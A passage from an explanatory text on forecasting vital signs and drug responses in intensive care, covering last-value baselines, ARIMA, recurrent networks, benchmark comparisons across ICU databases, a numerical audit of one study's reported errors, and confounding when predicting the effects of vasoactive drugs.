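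This is better evidence for recurrence than anything in the discharge study, but the test set was small. If it had a proportional share of the failures that came after hour 6, it contained about 28 of them and some 90 successes. For these numbers, a standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval for the AUC of roughly 0.71 to 0.91. Im and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.82, from repeatedly drawing three-quarters of the test sessions. These draws share most of their sessions and so give similar AUCs, which makes the interval much too narrow to show how the AUC might vary in another group of children. Both methods were tested on the same children, so the difference between them is more certain than either score, but a lead of a few hundredths could still be due to chance.

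The larger regression also had to estimate 301 weights from about 500 sessions and 140 failures, and with so few examples it can easily fit chance patterns. A regression on 20 well-chosen variables might have come closer to the LSTM. In the nasal-oxygen study by Pappy and colleagues, which used similar data, a plain LSTM did slightly worse than a logistic regression on the same variables.

Im and colleagues also argue that an AUC of 0.5 represents the clinical team's judgement, since the team had chosen to keep all these children on BIPAP, and that anything higher means the model has found new information. That goes too far, because a doctor can leave two children on BIPAP while being far more worried about one of them, and the difference can't be seen from the decision. Testing the claim would mean asking doctors at hour 6 which children they expected to fail, and scoring their answers in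 the same way as a model's. The discharge study could also have compared its model with a doctor's judgement, by having an experienced doctor write down at hour 12 the heart rate at which each child would be fit to leave.

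## Forecasting the next minutes and hours

In the discharge study, the network's simple baseline was a curve of heart rate against age. For forecasts over the next minutes or hours, the baseline is the last-value forecast, which repeats the patient's latest reading. It needs no training data and is hard to beat at short horizons.

### Why the latest reading is a strong forecast

Suppose a monitor stores a patient's heart rate every five minutes as 88, 90, 89, 91, 93, 92, 94 and 93 bpm. The table shows three ways of forecasting each reading from the third onwards, five minutes ahead. The first repeats the last value, the second adds the latest change to it, and the third always predicts 85 bpm, the unit's average.

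| Actual reading | Last value | Last value plus latest change | Unit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 90 | 92 | 85 |
| 91 | 89 | 88 | 85 |
| 93 | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| 92 | 93 | 95 | 85 |
| 94 | 92 | 91 | 85 |
| 93 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| **MAE** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |

Extrapolating the trend made the forecast worse because most of the small changes reversed within five minutes. A network could remove at most 1.5 bpm of error here, and some of that error is random variation that no model can predict.

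The picture changes as the forecast horizon gets longer. Suppose a vital sign varies around a steady average with variance σ², and two readings one horizon apart have a correlation of ρ. The average squared error of the last-value forecast is

2σ² (1 − ρ)

A slightly better method pulls the latest reading back towards the average:

forecast = average + ρ × (latest reading − average)

Its average squared error is σ² (1 − ρ²), the smallest possible for a straight-line formula that uses only the latest reading. The next table compares the two, with errors in units of σ².

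| Correlation ρ | Last value | Pulled back to average | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0975 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 23% |

Vital-sign readings five minutes apart are nearly the same, so a model can gain almost nothing over repeating the last value. Readings twelve hours apart are much less alike, so the last value is easy to beat. Once the correlation between the earlier and later readings drops below 0.5, repeating the last value does worse than always guessing the average.

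At long horizons, a network can be much more accurate than a forecast that repeats the last measured value just by learning to pull its forecasts towards the average, which takes one multiplication. To show that a network has learned something about physiology, researchers also need to compare it with a simple fitted formula.

### ARIMA and vector autoregression

The usual fitted formula for a single series is ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. It forecasts a vital sign from that sign's own past. The autoregressive part is a weighted sum of the latest values, and the moving-average part is a weighted sum of the model's latest forecast errors. "Integrated" means that the model can work on the changes between readings instead of the readings themselves. For changes, the formula is

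next change = c + a₁ × latest change + a₂ × the change before + … + b₁ × latest error + …

In ARIMA(p, d, q), p is the number of past values used, d is the number of times the series is differenced, and q is the number of past errors used. For example, ARIMA(1, 1, 0) predicts the next change from the latest one. If a₁ is −0.4, c is 0 and the heart rate has just gone from 94 to 93 bpm, the forecast is 93 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 93.4. The negative a₁ means that this patient's changes tend to reverse. If a₁ were also 0, the forecast would be 93, so the last-value forecast is the simplest ARIMA model with differencing.

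ARIMA is usually fitted to one patient's readings, which are few. Sharwardy, Sarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Predictive Capabilities of Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average and Linear Regression*, compared it with linear regression on hourly charts of 288 children recovering from heart surgery in Dhaka. They fitted the models to the first 48 hours of data. For blood pressure an hour ahead, the MAE was 2.2 mm Hg in ventilated children and 5.2 in newborns, and ARIMA had smaller errors than linear regression.

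That result is weak evidence for ARIMA because there were only three newborns, the researchers filled some gaps using later readings, and they did not compare ARIMA with simply repeating the last value. They also point out that ARIMA's main difficulty in intensive care is that it needs a long, regular series, while most stays provide a short, irregular one.

Vector autoregression (VAR) extends the idea to several signs at once. Each sign's forecast is a weighted sum of the recent values of all of them:

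xₜ = c + A₁xₜ₋₁ + A₂xₜ₋₂ + … + Aₚxₜ₋ₚ

Here x is the list of vital signs and each A is a grid of weights. One row of such a model, with invented weights, might be

next mean pressure = 16 + 0.9 × pressure now − 0.1 × heart rate now

For a patient with a blood pressure of 70 mm Hg, the model forecasts 71 if the heart rate is 80 bpm and 68 if it is 110. ARIMA can't make that distinction because it uses only the pressure. Using more signs means estimating more parameters, and a model of five signs with ten past values each has 255.

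Vector autoregression (VAR) can do very well or fail completely. He and Chiang (2025), in *Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU*, forecast vital signs in 15-minute steps for about six hours ahead. They trained their models on most of 9,638 patients from a Boston hospital and tested them on the remaining patients and on 35,286 from another medical centre. Their own model was a temporal fusion Transformer, which combines recurrent layers with a mechanism for weighing earlier time steps.

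At the other centre, VAR nearly matched He and Chiang's model, with an MAE of 6.5 mm Hg against 6.2 for mean blood pressure and 7.2 bpm for both models for pulse. DeepAR, the recurrent network in the comparison, had MAEs of 12.6 mm Hg and 14.0 bpm, but He and Chiang left most of its settings at their defaults while tuning their own model.

On the Boston test patients, VAR's errors were above 100 for both vital signs, probably because a VAR model makes long forecasts by feeding its own output back in. If the weights make an error grow by 20 per cent at each step, it is about 95 times larger after 25 steps. Checking the fitted weights would reveal this problem before anyone used the model. The study doesn't compare the models with a forecast that repeats the latest reading, so it doesn't show how much any of them improved on that simple method.

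### The Berlin benchmark

The earlier reference point for short forecasts is *Short-term vital parameter forecasting in the intensive care unit* (Hinrichs, Roeschl and colleagues, 2024), a study from a Berlin heart centre. It used data from the first 24 hours after heart or chest surgery in 24,831 adults. The researchers trained on 19,865 patients, tuned settings on 2,483 and tested on another 2,483. They also tested on 7,477 similar patients from the American eICU database.

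The six signs were systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen saturation and central venous pressure, which is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The monitors had stored a reading of each sign every minute. The researchers reduced these to one value every five minutes by taking the median of the current reading and the four before it, so no value used later readings. At each step, every model forecast all 24 horizons, from 5 to 120 minutes ahead.

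They compared nine models:

- the last-value forecast
- four other methods fitted to one patient and one sign at a time, namely ARIMA, exponential smoothing, the Theta method and a small neural network
- two larger neural networks, N-BEATS and N-HiTS, each trained on one sign across thousands of patients
- a GRU and a Transformer, each trained on all six signs together across thousands of patients

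Exponential smoothing and the Theta method estimate a patient's recent level and trend and project them forwards. The researchers refitted the single-patient methods every five minutes as new readings came in, starting with as few as five readings.

The GRU had the lowest overall error in both the Berlin and the American patients, followed by the Transformer. The GRU's gain was slight at five minutes and grew steadily with the horizon, as expected from the correlation formula. ARIMA's improvement on the last value was mostly negligible. Exponential smoothing and the Theta method were the worst models at 60 and 120 minutes, much worse than the last value.

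Hinrichs and colleagues suggest that these two methods failed because they relied too much on recent trends. Intensive care staff intervene when a patient's blood pressure falls, so it seldom keeps falling for two hours. A network trained on thousands of patients can learn this, but a model fitted to one patient can't. Staff usually aim for a mean pressure of at least 65 mm Hg and an oxygen saturation of at least 92 per cent, and the network can learn that values tend to return above those levels. Its forecast therefore already reflects the treatment that similar patients usually received.

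The overall ranking is based on the mean absolute percentage error, averaged over all signs and horizons. This measure gives central venous pressure a lot of weight because its values are low. An error of 2 mm Hg is 22 per cent of its median of 9, while an error of 2 bpm is about 2 per cent of the median heart rate of 89. The errors for each sign are better evidence, and by these too all four larger networks were consistently more accurate than the last value.

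The networks trained on one sign and those trained on six differed less from each other than either kind did from the single-patient methods. Most of the benefit apparently came from learning across patients, and less from combining signs. The models' inputs did not include data on drugs, blood tests or the operation. The patients were all in their first day after surgery, when heart rate and blood pressure are closely controlled, so the result might not hold for a patient with sepsis on the fifth day.

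### Fourteen models on five databases

Fracarolli and Riezler published the broadest comparison so far, *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, in November 2026. They forecast 94 variables hour by hour for 24 hours, using the previous 24 hours of data. They used five intensive care databases: MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV from Boston, eICU, the Swiss database HiRID, and records from a hospital in Mannheim. They trained and tested the models on different patients and scored forecasts only for hours in which staff had recorded a value.

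Each database had its own pool of 14 models, most of them tuned on that database. The table shows the average errors on vital signs for some of the models. These are mean squared errors on z-scores, so a model that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1. DenseAR is a non-recurrent network that forecasts in steps and feeds each forecast back in. Informer is a Transformer. Moirai and TiRex-2 came pretrained on large collections of other series, and the study used them without further fitting.

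| | Mannheim | HiRID | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stays | 2,889 | 5,543 | 18,242 | 29,604 | 49,533 |
| Always the average | 0.981 | 0.989 | 0.967 | 1.010 | 1.036 |
| Last value | 0.646 | 0.585 | 0.707 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moirai | 0.588 | 0.553 | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.604 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.578 | 0.554 | 0.578 | 0.638 | 0.575 |
| Linear model | 0.504 | 0.462 | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.538 |
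| LSTM | 0.494 | 0.464 | 0.473 | 0.525 | 0.477 |
| GRU | 0.481 | 0.428 | 0.466 | 0.520 | 0.476 |
| Informer | 0.471 | 0.442 | 0.466 | 0.529 | 0.479 |
| DenseAR | 0.477 | 0.417 | 0.459 | 0.530 | 0.473 |

Over a whole day, the GRU's RMSE was 14 to 19 per cent lower than that of using the last value as the forecast, across all five databases. On MIMIC-IV it was 18 per cent lower, equivalent to a 33 per cent reduction in squared error.

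But the linear model achieved most of the GRU's gain over the last value. On MIMIC-IV, the error was 0.772 for the last value, 0.600 for the linear model and 0.520 for the GRU, so the linear model achieved 68 per cent of the gain. The share is 66 per cent on MIMIC-III and eICU and higher on the two small databases. The errors of the last value and of the average on MIMIC-IV imply a typical correlation of about 0.62. At that correlation, the correlation formula predicts that pulling the latest reading towards the average would give an error of about 0.62, close to the linear model's 0.600.

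For vital signs, the GRU was the best of the 14 single models only on MIMIC-IV, but it was within 3 per cent of the best on the other databases. That gap is too small to rank the models reliably, because Fracarolli and Riezler found that training DenseAR four times from different random starts and combining the results cut its error by 1 to 5 per cent. They also had 258 to 290 trained versions of DenseAR per database to choose from, compared with 45 of the GRU, which alone could give DenseAR a small lead.

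### Where recurrent networks still lead

Apart from vital signs on MIMIC-IV, the GRU did best on the variables behind the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. It had the lowest error of any single model in the pool on three databases: 0.309 on MIMIC-IV (against 0.413 for repeating the last value), 0.397 on MIMIC-III (against 0.465) and 0.876 in Mannheim (against 1.040). It was also the best single model for drug doses on MIMIC-IV, with an error of 0.422 against 0.775.

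Fracarolli and Riezler counted how often each model had the lowest error for each variable at each hour of the forecast. On average, the LSTM was best in 1.3 per cent of cases, the GRU in 7.6 per cent, DenseAR in 27 per cent and STraTS in 28 per cent. STraTS is a Transformer that reads a record as a list of measurements instead of a table with blanks.

These shares fell when the researchers added a much simpler model, a gradient-boosted tree, which consists of a few hundred small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained a separate model for each variable, using fixed patient details and seven summaries of that variable's last 24 hours, such as its latest, lowest and highest values and the hours since it was last measured. The gradient-boosted tree had the lowest overall error of any single model on all five databases and won 66 per cent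 of the contests. The GRU's share dropped to 2.5 per cent, though it was 7.1 per cent on MIMIC-IV.

One reason may be that the tree received the age of the latest reading as an input, while the networks had to infer it from indicators of which hours had a measurement. Researchers could easily add the age as an input to a recurrent network too, and the tree's result is a good reason to do so.

The tree did best mainly on blood tests and rarely measured variables. For drug doses, it was 2.4 to 9.6 per cent behind the best network, which on MIMIC-IV was the GRU. The networks may have predicted doses better because the tree used only a variable's own history, while a dose depends on the patient's blood pressure and how staff decide to treat it.

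The last value again beat ARIMA, with a better average over all variables on each of the five databases, although the gap on MIMIC-IV was narrow (0.624 against 0.628). The ARIMA model had a fixed form, ARIMA(2, 1, 0), and was fitted to 24 hours of forward-filled data, so a carefully chosen version might have done better. Exponential smoothing was worse than ARIMA on all five databases.

### Combining models

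Since the best model changes from one variable to the next, Fracarolli and Riezler also took weighted averages of the models' forecasts, with separate weights for each variable. Suppose one model forecasts a heart rate of 90 bpm and another 98, and the true value is 95. Their squared errors are 25 and 9, which average 17. The average forecast, 94, has a squared error of 1. The difference, 16, is the squared distance of each forecast from their average, so averaging helps more when the models disagree and doesn't help when they all make the same error.

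The combination beat the best of the original 14 models by 6 to 11 per cent on the five databases. The gain averaged 3.7 per cent for vital signs, compared with 7.5 per cent for blood tests. On MIMIC-IV vital signs, the combination's error was 0.507, against 0.520 for the GRU. When the researchers added the tree to the pool, the combination still beat the tree by 2.9 to 5.9 per cent, although the difference on HiRID could have been due to chance.

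The weights also indicate when the last value is useful. For heart rate in eICU, which has a reading in almost 19 of every 24 hours, the last value got no weight. DenseAR got the most, 0.27, and the GRU and LSTM got 0.12 each. For lactate, which staff measured about 150 times less often, the last value got the largest weight, 0.29. It also got the largest weight for the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, probably because staff often leave an infusion unchanged for hours.

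A hospital can benefit without fitting these weights. Ranking the models on each variable and weighting the best five by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 recovered 76 to 87 per cent of the gain from the fitted combination.

### Transformers and pretrained models

Transformers haven't clearly displaced recurrent networks for predicting vital signs. The GRU beat a Transformer in Berlin. Across the five databases, Informer, also a Transformer, did slightly better than the GRU on one, matched it on one and did slightly worse on three. PatchTST, another Transformer, predicted vital signs worse than the GRU on all five.

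The two pretrained models predicted vital signs more accurately than repeating the last value, but less accurately than the linear model and every network in the table that had trained on the hospital's own data. Averaged over all 94 variables, TiRex-2 was slightly worse than repeating the last value on MIMIC-III and eICU. The pretraining data may also have included some of the four public databases, which would inflate the models' results. For now, they may be most useful in a hospital that has no records to train on.

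In some newer reports, recurrent networks do much worse than other models. *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a temporal fusion Transformer with extra training rules that help it cope with sudden changes. The model uses the previous 12 hours to forecast vital signs for the next two hours in ten-minute steps. These are some of the MAEs on test patients from MIMIC-IV.

| | OmniTFT | GRU | LSTM |
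|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (bpm) | 4.1 | 15.5 | 26.3 |
| Blood pressure (mm Hg) | 5.1 | 20.0 | 18.1 |
| Oxygen saturation (percentage points) | 1.0 | 18.3 | 9.4 |
| Temperature (°C) | 0.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

The GRU and LSTM figures are not a credible measure of what these networks can do. In the Berlin patients, half of all oxygen saturations were between 96 and 100 per cent, so always guessing 98 would give a much smaller error than 18 points. Always guessing 37 °C would likewise give an average temperature error well below 5.5 °C. A trained network that does worse than a constant guess has probably been trained incorrectly or given faulty input. OmniTFT also contains LSTM layers, so its result is hardly evidence against recurrence. The comparison table has no last-value forecast, which would have revealed the problem.

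The journal version of *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is stronger. It adds two recent pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0, to the comparison, fills gaps in the inputs using only earlier values, and scores predictions only for hours or minutes with a real measurement. OmniTFT had the lowest MAE for five of the eight targets and came second for breathing rate and third for temperature. It is a reasonable candidate for predicting vital signs over the next two hours, but the case for it should rest on this version.

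Researchers have also adapted language models to the task. *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins* describes DT-GPT, which uses data from a patient's first 24 hours to forecast hourly oxygen saturation, breathing rate and magnesium over the next 24. The data cover 35,131 patients from MIMIC-IV. The researchers chose these three variables partly because they varied the most over time. That variation makes forecasting harder for every method, especially one that repeats the last value, so a model that does better than others on these variables wouldn't necessarily do so on steadier signs.

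### Auditing a reported gain

In September 2026, Islam and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for recurrent networks than the other studies did. They forecast five vital signs one hour ahead with ARIMA, VAR, a feedforward network (which has no memory), a GRU and an LSTM. On 8,000 adult stays from MIMIC-III, the LSTM's RMSE was 67 per cent lower than ARIMA's. In the five-database study, which used a 24-hour horizon that favours networks, the GRU's RMSE was 14 to 19 per cent lower than that of repeating the last value.

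The two comparisons differ in several ways, some of which would enlarge the LSTM's lead. The one outside Berlin did not include a last-value forecast. This may not matter much, because ARIMA and the last value were about equally good in Berlin, but the last value is the first method to check when forecasting one hour ahead.

Two weaknesses described earlier also favour the networks. Islam and colleagues divided each stay by time, so every test patient's earlier hours were in the training data. They also filled some gaps by drawing a straight line from the last reading to the next. Their error formulas include every test hour, so a filled value can be a target as well as an input.

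None of this shows how much of the 67 per cent is real. The paper's own figures do allow another check. R², the share of the variation that a model explains, is defined as

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the test values

which can be rearranged to

variance of the test values = RMSE² / (1 − R²)

All five models forecast the same test values, so this should be the same for each. The figures are for MIMIC-III, with the RMSE on the paper's 0-to-1 scale.

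| Model | RMSE | R² | RMSE² / (1 − R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.251 | 0.710 | 0.217 |
| VAR | 0.218 | 0.760 | 0.198 |
| Feedforward network | 0.176 | 0.820 | 0.172 |
| GRU | 0.094 | 0.920 | 0.110 |
| LSTM | 0.082 | 0.940 | 0.112 |

The variance is about 0.22 when calculated from ARIMA's row and 0.11 when calculated from the LSTM's. Rounding can't produce a gap that large. Variation between training runs can't either, because even the ends of the reported confidence intervals that bring the two values closest give 0.19 and 0.14. The eICU figures show the same pattern, with 0.245 for ARIMA and 0.116 for the LSTM.

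One innocent explanation would be that the paper's R² is an average of five separate values, one for each sign. A model that did especially well on a sign with little variation could then have an R² that didn't match its overall RMSE. The errors for the separate signs rule this out:

| | Heart rate | Breathing rate | Systolic | Diastolic | Oxygen saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA's RMSE | 0.263 | 0.312 | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.181 |
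| LSTM's RMSE | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.059 |
| Ratio | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The R² values of 0.94 for the LSTM and 0.71 for ARIMA don't match the two models' errors. The LSTM's error is about a third of ARIMA's on every vital sign, so its squared error is about a ninth. Its unexplained share of the variance should therefore also be about a ninth of ARIMA's, however the five signs are weighted. ARIMA's share is 0.29, which would put the LSTM's R² at about 0.97. If the LSTM's 0.94 is right, ARIMA's R² should be about 0.44.

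So the RMSE and R² columns can't both be correct for the same forecasts of the same test values on the same scale. The arithmetic doesn't show which column is wrong, or why, but the two columns imply different sizes for the claimed margin. The next table gives the reduction in RMSE at each step, first from the reported RMSEs and then as implied by R².

| Step | From RMSE | From R² |
|---|---|---|
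| ARIMA to VAR | 13% | 9% |
| VAR to feedforward network | 19% | 13% |
| Feedforward network to GRU | 47% | 33% |
| GRU to LSTM | 13% | 13% |
| ARIMA to LSTM | 67% | 55% |

The models rank in the same order either way, and adding memory still gives the largest improvement. But the gain from the feedforward network to the GRU, which Islam and colleagues attribute to memory, could be 33 per cent instead of 47. That lower estimate does not yet account for the time-based split and the filled gaps.

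A high R² is also less impressive for a short forecast, because R² measures improvement over guessing the average, which is a poor method an hour ahead. Repeating the latest reading gives an R² of 0.90 whenever readings separated by the forecast horizon have a correlation of 0.95, by the formula for the last value's error.

### Checks for a forecasting study

Several research groups now build such safeguards into their tests. In *VitalBench*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for operating theatres, using data on 4,183 operations at two centres. They left gaps in the data unfilled and scored predictions only against measured values. Networks trained on the data with gaps did better than networks trained on filled data. Models trained at one centre usually lost accuracy at the other.

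A reader can apply most of these checks to a published study without its data:

- **Last value:** the study reports the last-value forecast's error on the same patients, separately for each sign and horizon.
- **Simple fitted model:** a linear model or a gradient-boosted tree has had the same data and similar tuning.
- **Patients:** no patient appears in both the training set and the test set.
- **Gaps:** the inputs use only earlier readings, and the score counts only values that someone measured.
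- **Plausible comparators:** every trained comparator does better than a constant guess.
- **Arithmetic:** RMSE² / (1 − R²) is about the same for every model on one test set.

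## Predicting how a patient responds to a drug

The networks that forecast blood pressure a few hours ahead were trained on data from patients under treatment, and Hinrichs and colleagues suspected that theirs had partly learned how clinicians intervene. A nurse about to raise an infusion rate wants to know specifically how much the increase will change this child's blood pressure. The Los Angeles group tried to predict this in 2019 with the same type of network that had predicted discharge values.

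### The Los Angeles titration study

In septic shock, sepsis leaves the circulation too weak to supply the organs. Doctors give fluid and then vasoactive drugs, which act on the heart and blood vessels. In *Predicting Individual Responses to Vasoactive Medications in Children with Septic Shock*, Fronda, Asencio and colleagues (2019) used records of 655 children from 2009 to 2017. All had an abnormal white cell count and a temperature above 38.5 °C or below 36 °C, and all received antibiotics and an infusion of dopamine, adrenaline (epinephrine) or noradrenaline (norepinephrine). They trained on 8,640 titrations (dose adjustments) and tested on 3,883. They report the split by episodes of illness and don't say whether each child's episodes were all kept in the same set.

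The researchers defined the response to a titration as the average of a vital sign over the hour after it minus the average over the two hours before it. If a child's heart rate averaged 110 bpm before and 125 bpm after, the response was +15 bpm. They ignored the two minutes around the titration in case the charted time was slightly wrong. They used two hours before the titration to get a fuller picture of the child's starting state, and an hour after it to look beyond the immediate reaction.

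Children in shock often receive several drugs at once, so a rise in blood pressure after a dopamine increase may be due to adrenaline that a nurse adjusted twenty minutes later. Fronda and colleagues therefore distinguished isolated titrations, in which staff changed one drug and no other vasoactive drug during the next hour, from overlapping ones. In the test set, 68 per cent of dopamine titrations were isolated, compared with 58 per cent for adrenaline and 51 per cent for noradrenaline.

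They compared two models. One was a straight line fitted separately for each drug and vital sign:

change in vital sign = slope × change in dose + intercept

The other model was an LSTM, again a separate one for each drug and vital sign. Its inputs were the child's vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and treatments up to the titration. The table shows both models' errors on all the test titrations, in bpm for heart rate and mm Hg for the pressures.

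| Drug | Vital sign | MAE, line | MAE, LSTM | AUC, line | AUC, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Heart rate | 9.34 | 9.18 | 0.528 | 0.559 |
| | Systolic | 10.80 | 10.51 | 0.500 | 0.564 |
| | Diastolic | 8.79 | 8.62 | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| | Mean pressure | 9.38 | 9.22 | 0.499 | 0.572 |
| Adrenaline | Heart rate | 7.87 | 7.77 | 0.503 | 0.597 |
| | Systolic | 11.84 | 11.68 | 0.500 | 0.557 |
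| | Diastolic | 9.13 | 9.12 | 0.498 | 0.541 |
| | Mean pressure | 10.10 | 10.02 | 0.498 | 0.532 |
| Noradrenaline | Heart rate | 8.57 | 8.38 | 0.528 | 0.563 |
| | Systolic | 10.35 | 11.15 | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| | Diastolic | 8.03 | 8.13 | 0.500 | 0.561 |
| | Mean pressure | 8.47 | 8.64 | 0.500 | 0.540 |

For dopamine and adrenaline, the LSTM's MAE was up to 3 per cent lower than the line's. For mean pressure after dopamine, the difference was 0.16 mm Hg. After noradrenaline, the LSTM did worse than the line on all three pressures, by 8 per cent for systolic. Fronda and colleagues suspect a shortage of data, which is plausible because the noradrenaline networks were trained on 715 titrations and the second of their three layers alone has about 525,000 adjustable numbers.

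The correlation between the predicted and actual responses was 0.20 for the LSTM, and the correlation between the dose change and the response was 0.05. The LSTM's predictions could therefore account for 4 per cent of the variation in response, and the dose change for 0.25 per cent. With a correlation of 0.20, even a perfectly scaled prediction would reduce the RMSE by only about 2 per cent, since √(1 − 0.20²) = 0.98, so the 1 to 3 per cent in the table is about what one would expect.

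The AUC in this study measures how well a model ranks titrations that were followed by a rise in a vital sign above those that weren't. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure changes of +6 and +1 mm Hg for two titrations after which the pressure rose, and +3 and −2 mm Hg for two after which it didn't. Of the four pairs that match a rise with a non-rise, the model orders three correctly, so the AUC is 0.75.

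Fronda and colleagues reduced each prediction to "rises" or "doesn't rise" before calculating the AUC. The AUC is then the average of the share of rises and the share of non-rises that the model predicted correctly. A model that always gives the same answer gets 100 per cent of one and none of the other, so it scores exactly 0.500. The line scored 0.500 for six of the twelve combinations, so it almost certainly predicted the same direction for nearly every titration. In effect, the LSTM was being compared with a constant guess. The LSTM scored 0.51 to 0.60.

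(The study's appendix lists coefficients for the lines, and these can't belong to the lines that the researchers scored. The intercept for mean pressure after dopamine is 75.5 mm Hg, which is a plausible pressure but not a plausible change in pressure. A line with that intercept would have missed by far more than 9.4 mm Hg.)

Isolated titrations gave slightly better results. The LSTM's correlation for mean pressure after dopamine was 0.29 on isolated titrations and 0.21 on the others, though Fronda and colleagues found no significant difference overall. On isolated titrations in children who later died, the LSTM's error for mean pressure was larger than the line's for all three drugs. For adrenaline, the errors were 9.8 and 9.2 mm Hg.

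For each extra microgram of dopamine per kilogram per minute, the middle half of the responses in mean pressure ranged from a fall of 7 mm Hg to a rise of 8. A doctor who wants to raise a child's pressure from 50 to 58 needs a prediction that is off by less than 9 mm Hg. Fronda and colleagues say that their predictions are not yet clinically applicable, and they propose adding monitor data and fuller records of fluids. The result supports the claim that a child's record contains some information about how the vital signs will change after a titration, but it doesn't show that the LSTM learned anything about the drugs.

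The ventilator study from Quebec had similar trouble with an easier version of the problem. *Using machine learning models to predict oxygen saturation following ventilator support adjustment* reports an AUC below 0.75 for each of three bands of oxygen saturation, in 610 children. Even those AUCs are probably too high, because the researchers divided rows of data at random between training and testing, so most children would have been in both sets.

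### Why more drug can go with lower pressure

Nurses usually raise the dose of a drug that increases blood pressure because the patient's pressure is falling, so the records contain many cases where a higher dose came just before a lower pressure. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication. The patient's condition is the confounder because it both prompts the treatment and influences the later measurement.

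Suppose that raising the dose of a drug always makes a patient's mean blood pressure 8 mm Hg higher an hour later than it would otherwise have been. An intensive care unit has 100 patients whose pressure is steady and 100 whose pressure is falling by 15 mm Hg an hour. Staff raise the dose for 10 patients in the first group and 90 in the second.

| Pressure before | Dose raised | Patients | Change in mean pressure (mm Hg) |
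|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Yes | 10 | +8 |
| Steady | No | 90 | 0 |
| Falling | Yes | 90 | −7 |
| Falling | No | 10 | −15 |

The average change in patients with a raised dose is

(10 × 8 + 90 × (−7)) / 100 = −5.5 mm Hg

In the others it is

(90 × 0 + 10 × (−15)) / 100 = −1.5 mm Hg

Pressure fell by 4 mm Hg more when staff raised the dose than when they did not, although the drug helped every patient who got it. For a model that knows only the dose, the correct forecast after an increase is a fall of 5.5 mm Hg, which minimizes the squared error. A doctor who concluded from this forecast that the drug lowers blood pressure would make a dangerous mistake.

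If the model's input also includes whether the pressure was falling, the model can compare patients of the same kind and recover the 8 mm Hg effect in each group. This gives an LSTM that reads the whole record an advantage over a straight line, but it can correct only for reasons for giving the drug that are in the record.

The way Fronda and colleagues measured the response adds to the problem. Suppose a child's mean pressure over two hours is 70, 68, 62 and 56 mm Hg. The nurse raises the dose, and the pressure averages 62 over the next hour. That is 6 mm Hg above the last reading, but the average before the dose change was 64, so the recorded response is −2. An LSTM given the last reading can predict much of this kind of response from the gap between that reading and the earlier average, without modelling the drug's effect. A regression on that gap and the dose change would have been a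 stronger baseline than the line.

A narrower time window helps a little. For patients given fluid quickly, *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) compares the median mean pressure 30 to 60 minutes after the fluid starts with a reference value from before it. The paper accurately describes this as the documented response following fluid, because a rise in that window may still have other causes.

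### What will happen, and what would happen

A prediction after a titration can answer either of two questions:

- **Under usual care:** given this patient's record, and given that staff have just raised the dose, what will the pressure be?
- **Under a chosen dose:** what would the pressure be if staff raised the dose, and what would it be if they left it alone?

Hospitals record patients' vital signs, so researchers can check a forecast of them directly. A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between their vital signs with the drug and without it, and hospitals record at most one of these outcomes. The other is a counterfactual, an outcome that would have followed a treatment the patient didn't get.

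A model can easily appear to answer the second question while answering only the first. *EHR2Path* (2025) describes a model that simulates a patient's future record, including blood pressure and the drugs that raise it. The paper's examples look plausible, although some predicted treatment changes come slightly late. The model forecasts what staff will probably do and what will probably follow. Anyone who replaced its predicted dose with another and read off the new pressure would be relying on associations like those in the table.

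### Weighting the patients

Since 2018, several groups have built recurrent networks for the second question. The first was the recurrent marginal structural network (R-MSN), which Lim, Alaa and van der Schaar (2018) introduced in *Forecasting Treatment Responses Over Time Using Recurrent Marginal Structural Networks*. It takes a method from epidemiology that gives more weight to patients whose treatment was surprising. At each step, the weight is

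weight = chance of this treatment given earlier treatments / chance of this treatment given the whole record

In the example, staff raised the dose in half of all patients, so the top of the fraction is 0.5. A patient with steady pressure had a 0.1 chance of an increase, so one who got it has a weight of 5. A patient with falling pressure had a 0.9 chance, which gives a weight of 0.56. The weighted average change after an increase is

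(10 × 5 × 8 + 90 × 0.556 × (−7)) / 100 = +0.5 mm Hg

and without an increase it is −7.5 mm Hg. The difference is 8, the true effect. *DeepBlip* (2025) describes the weighted patients as an artificial population that approximates a randomised trial, since in that population treatment no longer depends on the patient's condition.

R-MSN estimates both chances with LSTMs. Another LSTM is trained on the weighted errors to forecast one step ahead, and a final one starts from its memory and extends the forecast using only the planned treatments. Lim and colleagues tested R-MSN on simulated lung cancer patients, whose doctors treated large tumours far more often than small ones. When they simulated patients treated at random, R-MSN's RMSE one step ahead was 0.92 per cent of the largest possible tumour volume, against 4.84 per cent for the older method, which uses ordinary regressions.

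This method's weakness is that the weights multiply over time. A patient with a weight of 5 at each of five steps ends with a weight of 3,125 and can outweigh thousands of others. Lim and colleagues cap the most extreme 1 per cent of weights at each end, which makes the estimates more stable but reintroduces some of the bias.

### Hiding the reason for treatment

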